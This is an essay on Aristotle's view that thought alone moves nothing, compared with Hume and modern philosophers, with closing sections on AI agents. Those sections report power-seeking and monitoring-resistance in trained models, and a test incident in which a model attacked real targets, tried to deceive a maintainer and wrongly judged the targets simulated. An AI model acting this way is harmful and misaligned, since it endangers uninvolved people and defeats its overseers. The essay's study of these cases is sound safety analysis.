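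The two middle rows differ mainly in what the person ends up doing. Cummings (2022) argues that the self-controlled and the weak-willed are the same kind of person and differ only in degree. Aristotle partly supports this when he says that the self-controlled stick to their resolutions more than most people can, and the weak-willed less (1152a25–27). On this view, most people are somewhere in between, and the same person might refuse a drink on Monday and give in on Friday.

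Aristotle reports an argument that the weak-willed are harder to cure than the vicious. A vicious man acts on a conviction and could be argued out of it, but a weak-willed man already has the right conviction and acts against it. Aristotle quotes a proverb to illustrate the difficulty, "When water chokes, what is one to wash it down with?" (1146a35). He disagrees with the argument. He thinks vice has destroyed the vicious man's starting-point, his grasp of the right goal, and that no argument will restore it. The weak-willed man still has that starting-point and regrets what he does. Aristotle compares weakness of will to epilepsy, because it comes and goes, and vice to dropsy, because it is continuous (1150b32–35).

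In VII.10 Aristotle calls the weak-willed person "half-wicked" and compares him to a city that passes all the right decrees and has good laws but doesn't use them. The wicked person is like a city that uses its laws, but has bad ones (1152a19–24). The comparison fits VII.3 well, because laws are universal and somebody has to apply them to each case. Another lecture on health probably won't help the man on the diet, just as a better law wouldn't help a city that already has an excellent law against dumping rubbish in the river but no official who enforces it.

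### Was the knowledge insufficient, or was it missing?

Weakness of will is less direct evidence than it may seem for the claim that thought by itself moves nobody. The man who orders a third drink wants to stay sober, so his case doesn't show what knowledge does without desire. Aristotle's doctor is a better test of that. The drinker shows that a person can have the knowledge, the wish and the decision, and still not act on them.

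Whether a man who takes one drink too many knows better at the time depends on what we count as knowing. He could say why he should stop, he decided to stop for that reason an hour ago, and he will regret the drink tomorrow. In the ordinary sense that is enough for knowing, so this kind of knowledge is not sufficient for action. But Aristotle also has a stricter sense, in which the man must grasp now that this glass is one too many. On the most likely reading, he does not fully have this knowledge when he drinks, and Aristotle seems to think that nobody acts against it while they have it.

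This is consistent with VI.2, where Aristotle says that thought moves us only when it is practical and aims at an end. The universal premise in this kind of reasoning expresses something the person is after, and Müller takes it to stand for the decision itself. Someone who fully grasps "I should stop now" in this sense already wants to stop, so the thought that moves them is practical thought of this kind.

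The stricter claim may be true only by definition. If we say that people fully know what to do only when they do it, then nobody can act against full knowledge. Aristotle's remark about regaining knowledge helps because it separates the question of whether someone knows from the question of what he did. The drinker may come to his senses with the glass half empty and see clearly that he shouldn't have ordered it, though he can't undo what he has drunk. But since Aristotle won't accept what people say as evidence of what they know, he leaves no obvious way to tell whether a particular drinker had lost his knowledge or had it and ignored it.

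Aristotle builds action into his definition of practical wisdom. He says that a person has it "not by knowing only but by being able to act" (1152a8–9), so nobody who has it is weak-willed, though a clever person may be. Kraut suggests that weak-willed people lose what they know so easily because it was never much of an intellectual achievement. But more study wouldn't be enough to protect them, because practical wisdom also requires appetites that agree with reason. A temperate person doesn't want a third drink, though she may know no more about alcohol than a weak-willed person who does.

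## Is this the same as Hume's claim that reason alone cannot move us?

Aristotle's claim that thought by itself moves nothing sounds a lot like the view of the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776), who wrote in his *Treatise of Human Nature* that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Socrates rejected a similar picture of knowledge in the *Protagoras*, but Hume thought it was roughly right and didn't see reason's subordination to the passions as a defect.

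Aristotle agrees with Hume that nobody acts without a desire. But Hume also thought that reasoning can never give anyone an ultimate end, and Aristotle probably didn't.

### Hume's argument

In *Of the influencing motives of the will* (*Treatise* 2.3.3), Hume says that reasoning has only two jobs. It compares ideas, as in mathematics, and it works out causes and effects from experience. His argument goes roughly like this:

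1. Reasoning either compares ideas or discovers causes and effects.
2. Comparing ideas affects what people do only by helping them judge causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts to find out what sum will pay his debt.
3. Knowing that one thing causes another moves people only if they care about one of the two.
4. So reasoning alone never moves anyone to act.
5. Only something that could move a person by itself could hold back a passion.
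6. So reasoning alone can't hold back a passion either.

People seem to use reason to resist passion, as when someone on a diet refuses a slice of cake. Hume explains this by what he calls calm passions, such as love of life, kindness to children and "the general appetite to good", which cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason. In a later work, he says that what people commonly call reason is just a general, calm passion that takes a distant view. Aristotle also explains such cases as a conflict between two desires.

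Hume also sides with Aristotle against Socrates about weakness of will. He says people often knowingly act against their interest. He thinks a violent passion can overcome a calm one, so he doesn't need any special kind of ignorance to explain such actions.

Hume has another, much weaker argument. He claims that a passion doesn't represent anything, so his anger no more refers to an object than his height does. If so, a passion can't be true or false, and can't conflict with reason. People can call it unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief, either that its object exists or that some means will work. This is why Hume says it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger. But people are normally angry *at* someone, and four paragraphs later Hume describes resentment as making him desire another person's punishment.

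Hume adds that passions give way as soon as people see their mistake, as a longing for some fruit stops when they learn that it tastes bad. That is too optimistic, since plenty of people know that flying is safe and still shake at take-off. Aristotle can explain this fear, because he thinks appearances can survive a contrary belief. His example is the sun, which still looks a foot across to people who are sure it is bigger than the inhabited earth (428b2–4).

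### Two claims that come apart

Hume's position contains two claims that people often run together:

- **The motivation thesis:** reasoning never moves anyone to act without a desire.
- **The ends thesis:** reasoning never gives anyone an ultimate end.

Someone can accept the motivation thesis and reject the ends thesis. Suppose a man who has never cared about friendship reads an argument that it belongs to a good life, is convinced, and begins to want friends. He doesn't seek friends until he wants them, so the motivation thesis holds. But if the argument alone gave him the desire, the ends thesis is false. Hume would have to say that the man already wanted a good life and learned only what would give him one.

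Pearson (2020), in *How to Argue about Aristotle about Practical Reason*, divides the modern Humean theory of motivation into three principles, which separate these issues more finely. Philosophers use the word "besire" for a single state that is both a belief and a desire.

| Principle | Roughly what it says | A relevant passage in Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| "No Besires" | No mental state is both a belief and a desire | Thought asserts and denies, desire pursues and avoids (*Ethics* VI.2) |
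| "Motivation Out—Desire In" | People are motivated only if they have some desire to begin with | Mind never produces movement without desire (*On the Soul* III.10) |
| "Desire Out—Desire In" | Reasoning leads to a new desire only if it starts from an older one | Reason urges people towards what is best (*Ethics* I.13), which may count against the principle |

Rejecting any one of the three claims is enough to reject the Humean theory. Pearson thinks Aristotle plausibly accepts the first two, and finds some reason to think he might reject "Desire Out—Desire In". Pearson seems right to be cautious. One could also question whether Aristotle accepts "No Besires", since he describes decision as both reason and desire, but a decision could be a belief and a desire working together.

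Holt draws a related distinction between the source of practical reasoning's power to move the agent and its starting point as reasoning. When Aristotle says that practical thought begins from an object of desire, he may be describing only what moves the agent. If so, his statement supports the motivation thesis but leaves open whether the person had good reason to want the object.

Pearson holds that, for Aristotle, reason sets some ends, desire sets others, and sometimes both do, which directly contradicts the ends thesis. In *Commentary on Pearson*, Howard Curzer agrees with him about the passages and adds another argument. He identifies four features that Humeans want in a moral theory and argues that a Humean reading of Aristotle's texts would prevent us from finding any of them there. On that reading, Aristotle might be "technically Humean" but would reject the doctrines that attract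 people to Hume's theory.

This is a good reason for Humeans not to care whether Aristotle agrees with them, but it is weak evidence that he doesn't. He could have accepted the ends thesis along with other views that no modern Humean would like. We still have to settle the question from the passages, and the most important ones are about wish.

### Does wish belong to reason?

Aristotle seems to place wish in the part of the soul that has reason. Hume's general appetite to good has much the same object, but Hume would say people call it rational only because it is calm. Aristotle probably means more than that by linking wish to reason. If people can come to wish for things by reasoning about what is good, as Irwin thinks, then reasoning does supply new ends.

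In *Wish, Motivation and the Human Good in Aristotle* (2015), Gösta Grönroos argues instead that wish is a basic desire for the human good. This desire belongs to reason but isn't a product of reasoning, and it doesn't depend on any other desire or on a judgement that something is good. When people pursue something they wrongly think is good, they do so out of a wish for what really is good, without realizing this. A castaway who drinks seawater is thirsty for something that will restore his body, but he is mistaken about what will do it. On Grönroos's reading, a miser likewise wishes for a good human life and mistakes money for it.

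If this is right, Hume was correct that reasoning doesn't create our most basic end, but wish also has a correct object, which people can miss. The miser fails to get what he himself wishes for, so he doesn't merely have unusual tastes. Hume can't say this about a miser who is right about all the facts concerning money and friends.

It is hard to find any sign that the miser has this hidden wish. If every pursuit counts as a mistaken attempt to get the human good, nothing he does could show that he lacks the wish. Dissatisfaction might be a sign, and in *Nicomachean Ethics* IX.4 Aristotle says that bad people are full of regret (1166b24–25). But in Book VII he says that the self-indulgent person has no regrets. So it is hard to use regret as evidence for a wish that everyone is supposed to have.

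People who think Aristotle rejects the ends thesis also point out that the desiring part of the soul can listen to reason, as a son listens to his father. Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* (*Treatise* 3.1.1), allows reason two kinds of influence on conduct. It can excite a passion by revealing that a suitable object exists, or it can find a means to something we want. A father's advice seems to do more. He may tell his son that a joke was cruel, and the son, who had thought it funny, may come to dislike it. But Hume could reply that the father only pointed out that somebody was hurt, and that the boy's existing kindness made him dislike the joke. So the comparison with a father doesn't refute Hume, though it fits Aristotle's talk of desire obeying reason better than Hume's description of reason as the slave of the passions.

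Bermúdez looks for a middle way between the view that reason sets our goals and the view that character does, because he thinks neither can account for everything Aristotle says on the subject.

### From motivation to morality

Hume wanted the motivation thesis mainly as a premise for an argument about morality. In *Treatise* 3.1.1 he argues that moral judgements influence what people do, that reason alone has no such influence, and that "the rules of morality, therefore, are not conclusions of our reason". He supports this by asking what fact about a wrong act reason could discover. A sapling that overshadows and kills its parent tree has destroyed what produced it, just as a man does when he murders his father, yet nobody blames the sapling.

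The obvious difference between the murderer and the sapling is that the murderer chose to kill. Hume replies that the choice only causes the killing and doesn't change the relations between killer and victim. But Aristotle wouldn't treat a decision as just another cause. He thinks that whether someone acts unjustly depends partly on what they knew and decided, so the murderer and the sapling haven't done the same thing.

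Hume also argues that mistakes can't be the source of immorality, because mistakes of fact are innocent. Someone who bites into a bitter fruit, thinking it sweet, has done nothing wrong. Aristotle agrees about particular facts, but says in III.1 that people are to blame for ignorance of what they should aim at (1110b28–33). Hume replies that a mistake about right and wrong presupposes that right and wrong already exist, which Aristotle would readily accept.

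Modern philosophers usually put Hume's argument in terms of belief. The philosopher Michael Smith does so in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), a symposium with David Lewis and Mark Johnston. He lists three claims that are each plausible but seem inconsistent:

1. Moral judgements express beliefs.
2. Anyone who makes a moral judgement necessarily has some motivation to act on it, though perhaps not enough.
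3. Motivation consists partly of desire.

Together these imply that certain beliefs necessarily come with certain desires. But beliefs and desires are supposed to be separate states, so that anyone could have one without the other. Some philosophers, including A. J. Ayer and R. M. Hare, therefore deny that moral judgements express beliefs. On their view, when Anna says that she ought to help her friend, she is doing something like expressing approval or telling herself what to do, rather than stating a fact.

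Philippa Foot instead denied that moral judgements necessarily motivate. She compared them to rules of etiquette. Someone may know that a letter written in the third person should be answered in the third person, and not care. Foot asked why morality should be any different. She thought people usually do what they believe is right because their upbringing has also given them the desire to.

Interpreters disagree about which of these claims Aristotle would give up. None of the readings considered here has him deny that moral judgements express beliefs, since he says that the good person sees the truth about what is worth wishing for.

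| Reading of Aristotle | What he would say about the three claims |
|---|---|
| Character supplies the end (Moss) | A belief about what is good needn't motivate. It does so in people whose character makes the good attractive to them |
| Reason sets some ends (Pearson and Curzer) | All three can be true, because reason can produce a desire as well as a belief |
| Everyone has a basic wish for the human good (Grönroos) | Judgements about the good motivate because everyone already has this wish, not because of the judgement itself |
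| A virtuous person's perception explains the action (McDowell) | Motivation doesn't need a desire separate from the way the person sees the situation |

These are only the most natural combinations. A defender of Moss's reading could say, for instance, that someone with no attraction to generosity doesn't really believe that it is good. This would preserve the link between judgement and motivation, but we could then no longer say that a cynic knows what is right and doesn't care.

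### McDowell on seeing what to do

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell denies that a virtuous person needs a separate desire to act on what she sees. His example is a kind person, who can tell what a situation requires of her and acts for that reason alone. If she also needed the prospect of a good reputation to act, she wouldn't be acting out of kindness. McDowell concludes that her sensitivity to such requirements fully explains what she does, and that Socrates was close to the truth in saying that virtue is knowledge.

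A Humean will object that two people can see a situation in exactly the same way even though only one of them acts, so the one who acts must have something extra, presumably a desire. McDowell replies that they don't see it in exactly the same way. He takes from Aristotle the idea that a contrary desire clouds the weak-willed person's view.

McDowell also thinks that virtuous people don't weigh reasons against each other as the objection assumes. Suppose a woman misses an enjoyable party to talk to a friend in trouble. If she had to overcome a strong wish to go, she would be self-controlled rather than virtuous. To a virtuous person, the friend's trouble stands out, and the party gives her no reason to leave. He says that the friend's trouble "silences" the consideration of the party. He adds that no set of rules could tell her in advance which fact should stand out, so we can't split her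 outlook into a general desire plus a neutral description of the facts.

This is a good account of the temperate person, who doesn't have to fight her appetites. It works less well for courage, because Aristotle says a brave man finds the prospect of death painful, and more so because his life is worth living (1117b9–13). McDowell can say that this pain isn't a reason for the man to run away, but then his account depends heavily on the difference between feeling the loss and treating it as a reason.

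The best reply to McDowell comes from cases of depression. Smith quotes Michael Stocker's observation that depressed people may see "all the good to be won or saved" but lack the will to pursue it. Such people needn't have a contrary desire to cloud their view. McDowell could answer that depression also dulls their sense of what is good, and sometimes it surely does. But if he says this about every case, he has the same problem Aristotle had with the smoker who says "I know I shouldn't", because no failure to act could count against the theory.

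McDowell may not contradict Aristotle's claim that thought by itself moves nothing. He describes a virtuous person's conception of how to live as an "orectic" state, using Aristotle's word for desire. So he thinks that a virtuous person's actions involve desire, and that this desire is part of how she sees things. *Categorical Moral Requirements (2022)* defends his related view, directed against Foot, that moral reasons don't depend on what a person happens to want.

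### Nagel on desires that come from reasoning

Thomas Nagel argues against the Humean view in a different way in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He distinguishes desires that simply come to us, such as hunger, from "motivated" desires, which we reach by deliberating, such as the desire to go shopping after finding the fridge empty. Nagel accepts that people who act intentionally always have some desire to do what they do. But he says that in some cases, we can conclude that they have the desire just from the fact that a consideration moved them. If a man saves money because he will need it in ten years, we can say that he wants to provide for his future, but his reasoning may have produced this desire rather than started from it.

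This shows how little content the motivation thesis might have. Like Aristotle's claim that there is a wish behind every calculated action, it may be true only by definition.

The Humean's best reply is to ask where the chain of motivated desires ends. The desire to go shopping leads back to hunger, which nobody reasons their way into. The man with the savings may likewise have a standing concern for his own future, which could be one of Hume's calm passions. Nagel needs at least one chain that ends in a judgement with no earlier desire behind it, and he thinks prudence and altruism provide such chains. The Humean will say that people who look after their future selves or other people have a desire that is too calm to notice. Neither side can easily prove its case by looking at what people do. If Grönroos is right about wish, Aristotle is closer to the Humean here, since every chain ends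 in a basic desire.

### Smith's defence of Hume

Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, argues for the motivation thesis from the difference between believing and having a goal. Anscombe had illustrated this difference with a man who goes round a shop with a list, followed by a detective who writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective has made a mistake and should correct the list. If the shopper's list doesn't match, he should change what is in the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list, and desires are like the shopper's. Smith's argument then runs roughly as follows:

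1. When people have a reason that motivates them, they have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to be changed to fit.
3. Such a state is a desire, because a belief has to fit the world.
4. So a reason that motivates someone consists partly of a desire.

This is close to Aristotle's argument in VI.2 that pursuit is to desire what assertion is to thought, and he could probably accept all of it.

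But so could Nagel, which is a problem for it as a defence of Hume. It shows that the man with the savings has a desire, but not whether he got it by reasoning. Philip Pettit's reply, *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), argues that Smith neither brings out the central issue nor settles it in the Humeans' favour. Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, doubts that the contrast between the two lists is relevant. A defender of McDowell could also ask why one state couldn't fit both lists at once. When Anna sees that her friend needs help, her thought is mistaken if he doesn't need it, and she also sets about changing his situation.

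Smith doesn't think the motivation thesis commits him to the ends thesis. Looking back after thirty years in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) still accepts Hume's theory of motivation, but holds that people can have good grounds to criticize what someone wants for its own sake. One test, which he takes from Bernard Williams, is whether a person would want something if they vividly imagined it. He used to argue that there are things everyone would want for their own sake if their beliefs and desires were beyond such criticism. He now calls that argument a dead end and tries to find standards for desires in what it is to be an agent.

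So one of the best-known defenders of Hume on motivation disagrees with him about ends, and most of the readings above put Aristotle in a similar position. But Aristotle needs a stronger criticism of desires than the test of imagination provides. The landlord who cares only about money could imagine his tenants warm and happy in great detail and still feel nothing. His desires would pass that test, but Aristotle would say he is wrong about what makes a life good.

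## Does a system that knows things act?

In *Politics* I.4, Aristotle imagines tools that do their own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others", like the legendary statues of Daedalus or the self-moving tripods of the god Hephaestus (1253b33–1254a1). He says that if shuttles could weave and picks could play the lyre by themselves, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves.

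A self-working shuttle would weave because somebody wanted cloth, so it would fairly clearly serve that person's end. A tool that anticipates its owner would also need some grasp of what the owner wants, but Aristotle seems to think it could have that without wanting any cloth itself. But in the same chapter he treats slaves as living tools, and slaves obviously wanted things for themselves. So the fact that something serves another person's end doesn't tell us whether it also has ends of its own.

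### Aristotle's procedure as a program

A tool that carries out orders needs a way to get from the order to a first step, and AI researchers credit Aristotle with describing one. In the second edition of their standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig list "How does knowledge lead to action?" among the questions AI took from philosophy. They answer by quoting the cloak example and the passage of *Nicomachean Ethics* III.3 on working back from a goal. They call this passage an algorithm and say that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon implemented it 2,300 years later in their General Problem Solver (GPS).

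GPS compares the present situation with the goal and looks for an action that would reduce the difference. If that action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes the new goal. Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a parent who wants to get a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, and a car would reduce it, but the car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries and the parent can phone it, so the chain ends in a phone call, much as Anna's did.

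The textbook's claim is right, with two small qualifications. GPS keeps checking the goal against the present situation, whereas Aristotle describes a search that runs backward from the end. Russell and Norvig also complain that this kind of analysis gives no way to choose when several actions would achieve the goal. Aristotle does give a rule for this case, which is to take the easiest and best way, but the textbook's readers can easily miss it because the quotation drops the words "by several means". The complaint is still partly fair because the rule is so vague.

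The source of the goal matters more here. Someone gives it to GPS as an input. Without a goal, the program would still contain all its information about which actions reduce which differences, but it would have nothing to work back from. That fits Aristotle's claim that thought moves us only when it aims at an end. But nobody supposes that GPS wanted to solve its puzzles, so a system can reason toward a goal without desiring it. The desire belonged to the person who typed the goal in, as with the shuttle.

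### A system that knows and wants nothing

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a system with no goals. TRT World, in *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, quotes him as saying that we can imagine "pure knowledge machines", which have no self and no goal for themselves. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to develop the idea, works on the principle that a system can understand the world to any depth without having preferences about what happens in it. Aristotle's example of the doctor, who can know all of medicine and treat nobody, rests on much the same principle.

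Bengio and his colleagues set out the design, which they call "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would generate theories that could explain the system's data, and another would use those theories to estimate how probable an answer to a question is. The paper argues that an agent needs intelligence, ways of affecting the world, and goals to be dangerous. Scientist AI would have intelligence, but very few ways of affecting the world and no goals.

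Its definition of having a goal is close to the argument in *Metaphysics* IX.5. A goal-directed agent "breaks an a priori symmetry by preferring one environmental outcome to another". Like the doctor who can cure or poison, such an agent has more than one outcome open to it until it prefers one. But the modern definition is broader. Under it, a program that sorts things into classes has a preference if someone has set it to give one class double weight. Aristotle would hardly call that a desire, since the program isn't aware of anything as good or pleasant.

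By this test, Scientist AI is like the doctor's knowledge. Asked about a dose, it would estimate how likely the dose is to steady the patient's heart or stop it, and a poisoner could use the answer as easily as a nurse could. The 2025 paper acknowledges this and adds that a user could turn the system into an agent, even by accident. The user would only have to keep asking what someone with a certain goal would do next and connect the answers to software that carries them out. In Aristotle's terms, the user would supply the premise about the good, and the system would supply the premise about the possible.

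It is harder to make sure that nothing like a preference develops while the system is learning. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose three safeguards:

1. They would relabel most of the training text, so that "X" becomes "this author wrote X". If a character in a novel begs not to die, the system has to explain why somebody wrote that, and doesn't learn to beg.
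2. They would train the system on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after people use its answers.
3. Before releasing an answer, separate code would ask the system how likely the answer is to cause harm, and withhold it if the risk is too high.

The second safeguard matters most for the comparison with Aristotle. He thinks people come to want things partly by doing them and enjoying them, so a system that gains nothing from the effects of its answers has no obvious way to start wanting those effects.

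Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous system:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

Suppose we group all the systems that training could produce by their score on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous systems in any group before training starts, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous system would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that *R* is small because a disaster would take many coordinated wrong answers, and that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards giving those answers. This is plausible, but they haven't measured either number. The relabelling in the first step is also only a list of requirements so far, and the guarantee doesn't cover people who misuse honest answers.

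### Is answering already acting?

A doctor who says "that dose would stop his heart" hasn't poisoned anyone, but somebody may act on what she said. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that even a system that only answers questions may count as an agent, because people may act on its answers. For example, if it aimed to be right as often as possible in the long run, it would have a reason to make the world more predictable.

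The second safeguard is meant to deal with this, since a system that is never rewarded for changing the world has not learned to change it. Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to deal with. Suppose depositors ask whether their bank will fail. If the system answers yes, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it answers no, they leave their money in and the bank survives. Either answer would be true once given, so the system can't choose between them by knowledge alone.

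Bengio and colleagues would leave this choice to the code around the predictor, which would follow criteria that people have written down and can inspect. That seems the right place for it, but part of the objection is still correct. Even if the predictor has no preferences, the whole system that talks to the depositors acts on a preference that its designers put there.

Aristotle would also say that thinking is a way of acting. In *Politics* VII.3 he says that thoughts we have for their own sake are more truly practical than those we have for the sake of results (1325b16–21). But a geometer who thinks this way wants to know something, and the *Metaphysics* opens with the claim that everyone by nature wants to know. Bengio's comparison of a pure knowledge machine to a scientist is therefore slightly misleading. A scientist who did not want to find anything out would never start an experiment,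 whereas the machine would compute an answer because someone else had asked a question.

### Cleverness and the orthogonality thesis

In a CBS News interview, *We're racing towards huge dangers*, Bengio described the worry behind his proposal, that intelligence can serve goals that are not ethical. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already named a general version of this idea the orthogonality thesis. On this thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant system could care only about making paperclips.

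Bostrom claims that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Aristotle could accept this if "intelligence" means cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal a person has set. Bostrom uses the word in a similar sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. But Aristotle would deny the claim about practical wisdom, because he thinks nobody can have practical wisdom and a bad goal. The two views don't conflict, since Bostrom can accept that a system with practical wisdom would be safe and still say that nothing guarantees a very intelligent system will have it.

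Aristotle gives us a reason to doubt one hopeful reply to Bostrom, that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what is good and then pursue it. He says that vice distorts people's view of the end but not their understanding of geometry. So a system could get much better at mathematics without getting any better at seeing what is worth doing, and its mathematical progress would be no evidence that it had. On the rationalist reading of Aristotle, reason does help people see the right end, but only if they have decent habits.

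### What plays the part of desire in an AI agent?

Scientist AI is a proposal, but companies now sell agents that act. These agents write and run software, send messages and carry out long tasks with little supervision. If Aristotle is right that nothing acts on thought alone, something in or around them must function as desire.

In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) classes AI systems as artefacts, which for Aristotle have no inner source of change of their own. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, and being a bed doesn't make it do anything. An AI system's ends likewise come from the people who design, train and use it, and ends from different sources may conflict.

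Fourie uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity to explain why researchers expect AI systems with very different goals to seek resources or avoid being shut down. Aristotle's example is a saw, which must be made of iron if it is to cut. The necessity is hypothetical because it depends on the purpose. In the same way, a system that has to finish a long task must keep running until the task is done. Fourie concludes that people should manage these tendencies instead of hoping to eliminate them. He also allows that some of this behaviour arises by accident, from the way training, users and infrastructure happen to interact.

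This explains what an end requires, but a saw doesn't go looking for the iron it needs. To explain why an agent takes steps to keep running, we need something in the agent that responds to the requirement, and in *On the Soul* that is desire. An end that comes from outside can still become the agent's own. Children get many of their ends from parents and laws, and Aristotle thinks these become their own with practice. He would say that a child has a nature that can take on such habits and a machine does not, but that claim needs an argument, and classing AI systems with beds assumes it is true.

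Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, looks inside the system. Researchers have found patterns in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotion concepts, and when they changed these patterns the model became more or less likely to cheat at tasks, blackmail people or flatter users. So the patterns affect what the model does, which makes them more like desires than anything in a bed. Zare stresses that this doesn't show that the model feels anything. She also thinks it falls short of character, which would take three further conditions:

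- a body, or something like one, that the system has to keep in order, so that things can go well or badly for it;
- continuity over time, so that episodes add up to a history;
- a model of itself that connects this history with lasting values.

Aristotle would probably agree about the first, since he explains the attraction of food by the state of the hungry animal. But Zare's conditions are for character, and an agent may need less to have desires. Aristotle thinks very simple animals have appetites, though they make no decisions and have no idea of themselves. Zare also points out that a system could meet all three conditions and still organize itself around terrible ends.

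Others deny that machines could be virtuous in the full sense. Constantinescu and Crisp, whom Zare cites, argue that robots lack right feeling, decision and practical wisdom. Ruth Groff and John Symons hold that practical wisdom is a rational power, and that picking up regularities from data doesn't amount to having one. Aristotle's remarks on equity support them, because the equitable judge has to see when a rule that usually works has failed. But Aristotle also thinks people acquire this ability through experience of many particular cases, so learning from examples can't by itself disqualify a machine. A better objection seems to be that machines lack a desire to get the case right.

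The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* questions whether agents should have goals. It argues that rational people who do mathematics or look after a friendship are taking part in a practice, in which doing well now tends to lead to doing well later, rather than aiming at a final goal. Someone who cares about kindness tries to promote it kindly and wouldn't bully people into it. An AI system devoted to mathematics in this way might have no reason to seize the world's computers, since doing so isn't mathematically excellent. The essay acknowledges, however, that the limits of a practice can be unclear.

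This is close to Aristotle's view that the end of action is acting well, while the end of building is the house. But he thinks people do have a final goal, which is happiness. A practice also needs participants who care about it. A system that only predicted what a good mathematician would do next could follow every standard of the practice, but it would stop when nobody asked it for another step.

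Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, tried to train something like character into models. They wrote three "constitutions", or lists of principles. One described an Aristotelian virtuous agent, one a subordinate agent based on Aristotle's account of the natural slave, and one a generally helpful and harmless assistant. A model criticized and rewrote answers using each list, and they then trained models on the rewritten answers. They started with a small model, Mistral-7B, and repeated the main tests on two larger ones.

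With more training, the virtuous models became more inclined to seek power, resist monitoring and stand their ground, both in what they said and in simulated tasks. But they were especially good at refusing to help with weapons, crime or harassment. The subordinate models were the least inclined to seek power, but people could most easily get them to do harm. Aristotle's argument about the doctor would lead us to expect that subordinate models could easily be used for harm, because an agent that takes its ends from whoever is in charge will help a poisoner as readily as a nurse.

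The first result depends more on how the researchers understood virtue. Their virtuous constitution emphasizes autonomy and self-worth, so it isn't very surprising that the models came to favour independence. Aristotle's virtuous people also obey good laws, and their education starts with listening to others. A constitution that gave more weight to both might produce a different model, and this would be worth testing before concluding that virtue itself is the danger.

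### When a model's judgement and its conduct come apart

If knowledge isn't enough to make people act, we might expect AI models to sometimes fail to do what they can say they should do. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied et al., 2025) measured this gap in a simple game. The player repeatedly chooses between buttons that pay out at different unknown rates, and has to balance pressing the best one so far against trying the others. The researchers told a Google model, Gemma 2 27B, to calculate a score for each button by a standard method and then press the one with the highest score.

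The model's reasoning was correct 87% of the time. But when it reasoned correctly, it pressed the button the method selected in only 21% of cases, and in 58% it pressed the one that had given the best rewards so far. The researchers then trained models on reasoning the models had generated themselves, rewarding good choices, and the gap between reasoning and action narrowed.

The model is like a lyre player who can read the music but whose fingers still follow habits from years of bad practice. Its behaviour looks like weakness of will, but there is little reason to suppose that an appetite for the familiar button overcame its better judgement. The remedy was more practice, as Aristotle would have recommended, though it needn't have worked by changing what the model enjoyed.

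A more serious case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026 it asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the test ran with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. According to AISI (2026), in the worst run the model tried to compromise a real software project and deceive its maintainer, but it did no actual harm.

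AISI then investigated why this episode happened. Its researchers gave the model a summary of what it had done so far, and either let it carry on or asked it whether carrying on would be harmful. They also edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the edit didn't lower the rate of attacks, although the model, when asked, agreed that attacking would be harmful. Its written reasoning often wrongly concluded that the target was simulated, but never that a simulated target was real.

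Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 went on to attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

This case closely resembles the one in *Nicomachean Ethics* VII.3. Like the dieting man with his slice of cake, Mythos 5 apparently kept the general judgement that attacking real people is harmful, but misjudged whether this particular target was real. AISI calls this motivated reasoning because the mistakes all favoured continuing the task. Aristotle likewise thinks that the appetite comes first and causes the ignorance.

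But the comparison fails in several ways. The model gave its judgement in one run and attacked in another, so the judgement may not have been present when it attacked. A weak-willed person also acts against a decision, and there is no sign that the model had decided not to attack. If its only goal was to finish the task, it would be closer to Aristotle's clever person than to his weak-willed one. And its statement that the attack would be harmful might be no better than a drunk reciting Empedocles, since a language model can produce the right sentence without that sentence affecting what it does next.

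These gaps are good evidence that a correct judgement isn't enough to control what a model does, even when the model can state that judgement on request. They are much weaker evidence of desire. Something besides knowledge must have determined what the model did, but it could have been a habit left by training, the wording of the summary, or an end the model was pursuing. The difference between the four models doesn't show which it was, because they probably differ in ability as well as in what they tend to pursue. AISI warns that written reasoning can't show what drove the model, that its tests covered only cybersecurity, and that models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

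Researchers can repeatedly return a model to the same moment, change one thing and see what happens, which Aristotle couldn't do with a drinker. If a walker who usually stops at a bakery passes it after lunch, he had probably been stopping because he was hungry. Similarly, if someone gave Mythos 5 the protected data halfway through and the attacks stopped, that would suggest it had been attacking to get the data. It would then have an end in at least the sense that a GPS has one, but we still wouldn't know whether getting the data was good or pleasant for the model.
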